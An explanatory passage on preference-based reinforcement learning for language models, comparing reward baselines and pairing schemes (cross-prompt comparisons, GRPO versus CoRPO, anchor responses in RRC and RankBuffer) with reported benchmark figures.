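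Two further tests support the explanation. Sun and colleagues scored ten responses to each prompt with an existing reward model and compared only the two in the middle. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to improve the selection, and comparing across prompts helped a great deal. When they instead paired the best response with the worst, comparing across prompts helped little but did no clear harm. Randomly chosen pairs had score gaps about as small as those of the middle pairs, so similar responses are probably a common problem.

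The weak point is that the annotators were simulated. An existing reward model scored each response, and the simulation chose the higher-scoring one with a probability that depended only on the gap between the scores. This assumes that comparing a tax answer with an answer about the sky is no harder than comparing two answers about the sky, but people may find it much harder. And if the reward model was trained only on comparisons within prompts, the simulated choices across prompts also depended on the arbitrary constants c(x).

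*Reviving The Classics* (2025) also tested comparisons across prompts, in a study of which pairs to label first. They made learning more efficient in most cases under every selection method tested, and the gain was clearest with a method that selects uncertain pairs. The study used the same three families of base model as the earlier work (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B), so it extends the earlier result more than it independently tests it. For a developer with human annotators, sampling more varied responses to each prompt is the safer remedy, because the annotators still compare answers to the same question.

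### The best of a bad group

Suppose all four answers about the sky say that it reflects the sea, and one is clearer than the rest. That answer beats the other three and gets a positive advantage, so training makes it more probable. Comparing the answers only with each other gives the policy no signal that all four are unacceptable.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, measured how often failed responses get a positive advantage. They trained Qwen3-8B to rate pairs of solutions, with rewards of 1 or 0.5 for putting the correct solution ahead and −1 or −2 for failing to. In a batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of the responses had failed and still got a positive advantage. In a group with rewards of −2, −2, −2 and −1, for example, the mean is −1.75, so the last response gets an advantage of +0.75.

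They fix this by using the group mean as the baseline only when it is above a fixed standard, here 0. Otherwise the baseline is 0, and the last response in the example gets an advantage of −1. A failed response can therefore never get a positive advantage. The group mean was the baseline for about 30% of responses at the start of training and about 80% by the end.

| Training data | Same subject, GRPO | Same subject, CoRPO | Other subject, GRPO | Other subject, CoRPO |
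|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 67.1% | 65.5% | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% | 47.0% | 47.2% |

The figures are average accuracy over 16 attempts. Both times, CoRPO lost about 1.5 points on the subject it was trained on. On the other subject, it gained 1.5 points the first time and almost nothing the second. This modestly supports the claim that CoRPO learns more general skills. Garg and colleagues also object that the group mean falls below the policy's true average about half the time, which makes advantages too high. But the group mean is above the true average about as often, and these errors cancel over many groups.

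A fixed baseline has less effect than it appears to. Suppose a policy writes one of two answers with equal probability, and both are failures, with rewards of −1 and −2. The direction terms are +½ and −½.

| Baseline | Update after the −1 answer | Update after the −2 answer | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5, the average reward | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0, a fixed standard | −0.5 | +1 | 0.25 |

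With the fixed standard, training discourages both answers, but the worse one twice as strongly, so probability shifts from the worse answer to the other. On average, the policy moves towards the less bad answer as fast as before, but the updates are noisier. CoRPO's average update can differ only because its baseline switches between two rules, depending on the rewards in the group.

If the rewards are accurate, moving towards the less bad answer is desirable, because partial progress may lead to a correct answer later. It becomes harmful when the ranking of the failures is wrong or irrelevant. *Reasoning Arena* gives an example from a group where every answer is wrong and the correct answer is 27. One trace guesses 41 with hardly any reasoning, and the other extrapolates a false pattern from small cases and gets 20. The judge prefers the second, partly because 20 is closer to 27, although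 numerical closeness is no sign of better reasoning here. After standardisation, the best trace in such a group can get as large an advantage as a correct answer in another group.

A developer has to give all failures the same reward to stop the policy from learning from the order among them. Groups with only wrong answers then have zero advantages again, so whether to do this depends on whether the judge can recognise useful progress in a wrong answer. BRPO's filter doesn't help, because it rejects references that are unusual for their group and so accepts a uniformly bad group.

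Fixed references do at least show whether the policy is improving. Yang and colleagues used their tournament rewards during training only to check that the reward computation was working, and measured progress with separate tests. In RRC, Wang and colleagues also tried comparing each candidate with several *anchors*, which are responses from a fixed model, and rewarding it for each anchor it beat. The average reward can then rise as the policy improves. But GRPO still subtracts the group mean, so here too the best response in a bad group gets a positive advantage if it beats more anchors than the others.

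With an 8-billion-parameter judge and one verdict per pair, anchors scored 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.0% on Arena-Hard's second version, while comparisons within the group scored 38.7% and 9.0%. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, anchors scored slightly lower on AlpacaEval 2 (35.8% against 36.4%) and higher on Arena-Hard (9.8% against 8.8%). Anchors require one judge call for each candidate and anchor, so eight candidates and eight anchors take 64 calls, more than twice the 28 needed to compare all pairs of candidates. Anchors take fewer calls only when their number is less than half the number of other candidates in the group.

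A fixed set of anchors also becomes useless once every candidate beats every anchor, because all the rewards are then equal and the policy stops learning. *RankBuffer* (2026) avoids this by keeping responses that the judge has already ranked as a quality scale for each prompt. It places new candidates roughly on this scale and compares them more closely only where necessary. As the policy improves, RankBuffer adds better responses to the top of the scale and removes anchors that are no longer useful. On four benchmarks it did about as well as the strongest ranking methods, with substantially less judging.
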